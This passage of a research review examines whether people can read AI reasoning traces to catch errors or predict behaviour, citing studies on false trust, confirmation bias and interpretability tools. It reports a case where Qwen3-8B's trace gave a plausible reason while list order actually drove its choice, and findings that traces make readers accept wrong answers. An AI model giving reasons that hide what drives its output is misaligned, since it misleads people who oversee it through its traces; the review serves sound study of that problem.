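One published question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and readers must pick the earlier step whose removal changes the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the step that repeats the numbers from the problem, but the model can still find those numbers in the prompt if that step is missing. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model starts on a different part of the problem, though it may still reach the same answer. The study shows that people are poor at predicting such local effects, but they might do better at finding the steps that decide the answer.

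Participants scored 37.8% on the DeepSeek traces and 20.9%, worse than guessing, on the Qwen traces. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few misleading ones could account for much of the difference.

Readers also look for different things. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, others went to key assumptions or results, and others looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Many found long traces overwhelming.

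A reader who misjudges individual steps might still get some use from a trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to university entrance problems in science and maths that they probably could not solve themselves. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and there were 25 people in each group. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

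| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted many more correct answers and about as many wrong ones. The trace did not help them catch errors, but their overall accuracy equalled that of the group that saw arguments on both sides. With about 100 wrong answers per group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

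### Agreement and confirmation bias

The closest evidence on confirmation bias comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each of 800 people saw a picture and description of one social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

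| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82), and people who agreed more were somewhat less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). Confirmation bias could explain why they reported fewer errors, but it's also possible that noticing a contradiction led people to reject the verdict. The latter explanation is more plausible because participants answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

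In a better test, people would give their own verdict before seeing any reasoning. The experimenter could then randomly assign each person a trace that ends in the same verdict or the opposite one, with the same kind of error in both. If people missed more errors in traces that supported their own verdict, that would be direct evidence of confirmation bias.

People also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. They did so in 47.0% of cases with neutral wording and 40.5% with words such as "definitely". These averages appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues found that confident wording had the largest effect when a step was missing.

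Some research on confirmation bias in reasoning traces concerns the model's bias rather than the reader's. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), for example, examines how a model's prior beliefs influence its reasoning and answers.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict the result of an experiment. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function produces. Renaming the two inputs a and b reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names apparently caused the error.

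Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. The score is again AUROC, here the probability that Opus rated a random effective edit above a random ineffective one.

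Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. It did no better when it could also use one of three interpretability tools that read the network's internal activity. It scored 0.810 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activity; 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in words; and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into labelled features. None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

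The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely said whether one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions stated the relationship in only 0.6% of cases. Opus had to work out the relationship itself, much as viewers of Atari saliency maps had to decide how a bright patch related to the agent's next move.

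The result covers only three tools, none of which could alter the network, and only behaviour whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. The researchers accept that, in such cases, anyone with access to the model could just run it on the edited prompt. They regard the test as a stand-in for harder cases where no clean edit exists.

The researchers also ran their method on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible. In one case, the model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always chose it, and the reason given in its trace was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Most readers would accept the stated reason, and nothing in it suggests that the order of the list mattered.

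### Blind labels and claims fixed in advance

There appears to be no survey of claims about reasoning traces comparable to the survey of 46 claims about Atari maps, so it is hard to say how often researchers label traces blind or state their claims before testing them. Some studies do take these precautions. Levy and colleagues publicly registered their study design and analysis plan in advance, and the two people who checked Jia and Mu's labels did not see the original labels.

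Karvonen and colleagues built similar safeguards into an automated process. Before any edits, the investigating model wrote a yes-or-no question that defined the behaviour, and a separate model used that question in every experiment to count how often the behaviour occurred. Another model described each edit without access to its result, so the description could not reveal the result to Opus.

These safeguards protect the measurements more than the explanations. The investigating model wrote its account of the cause after seeing the experiments, so it could have fitted the account to the results. Karvonen and colleagues therefore take every label in their evaluation from the measured effect of an edit, rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth.
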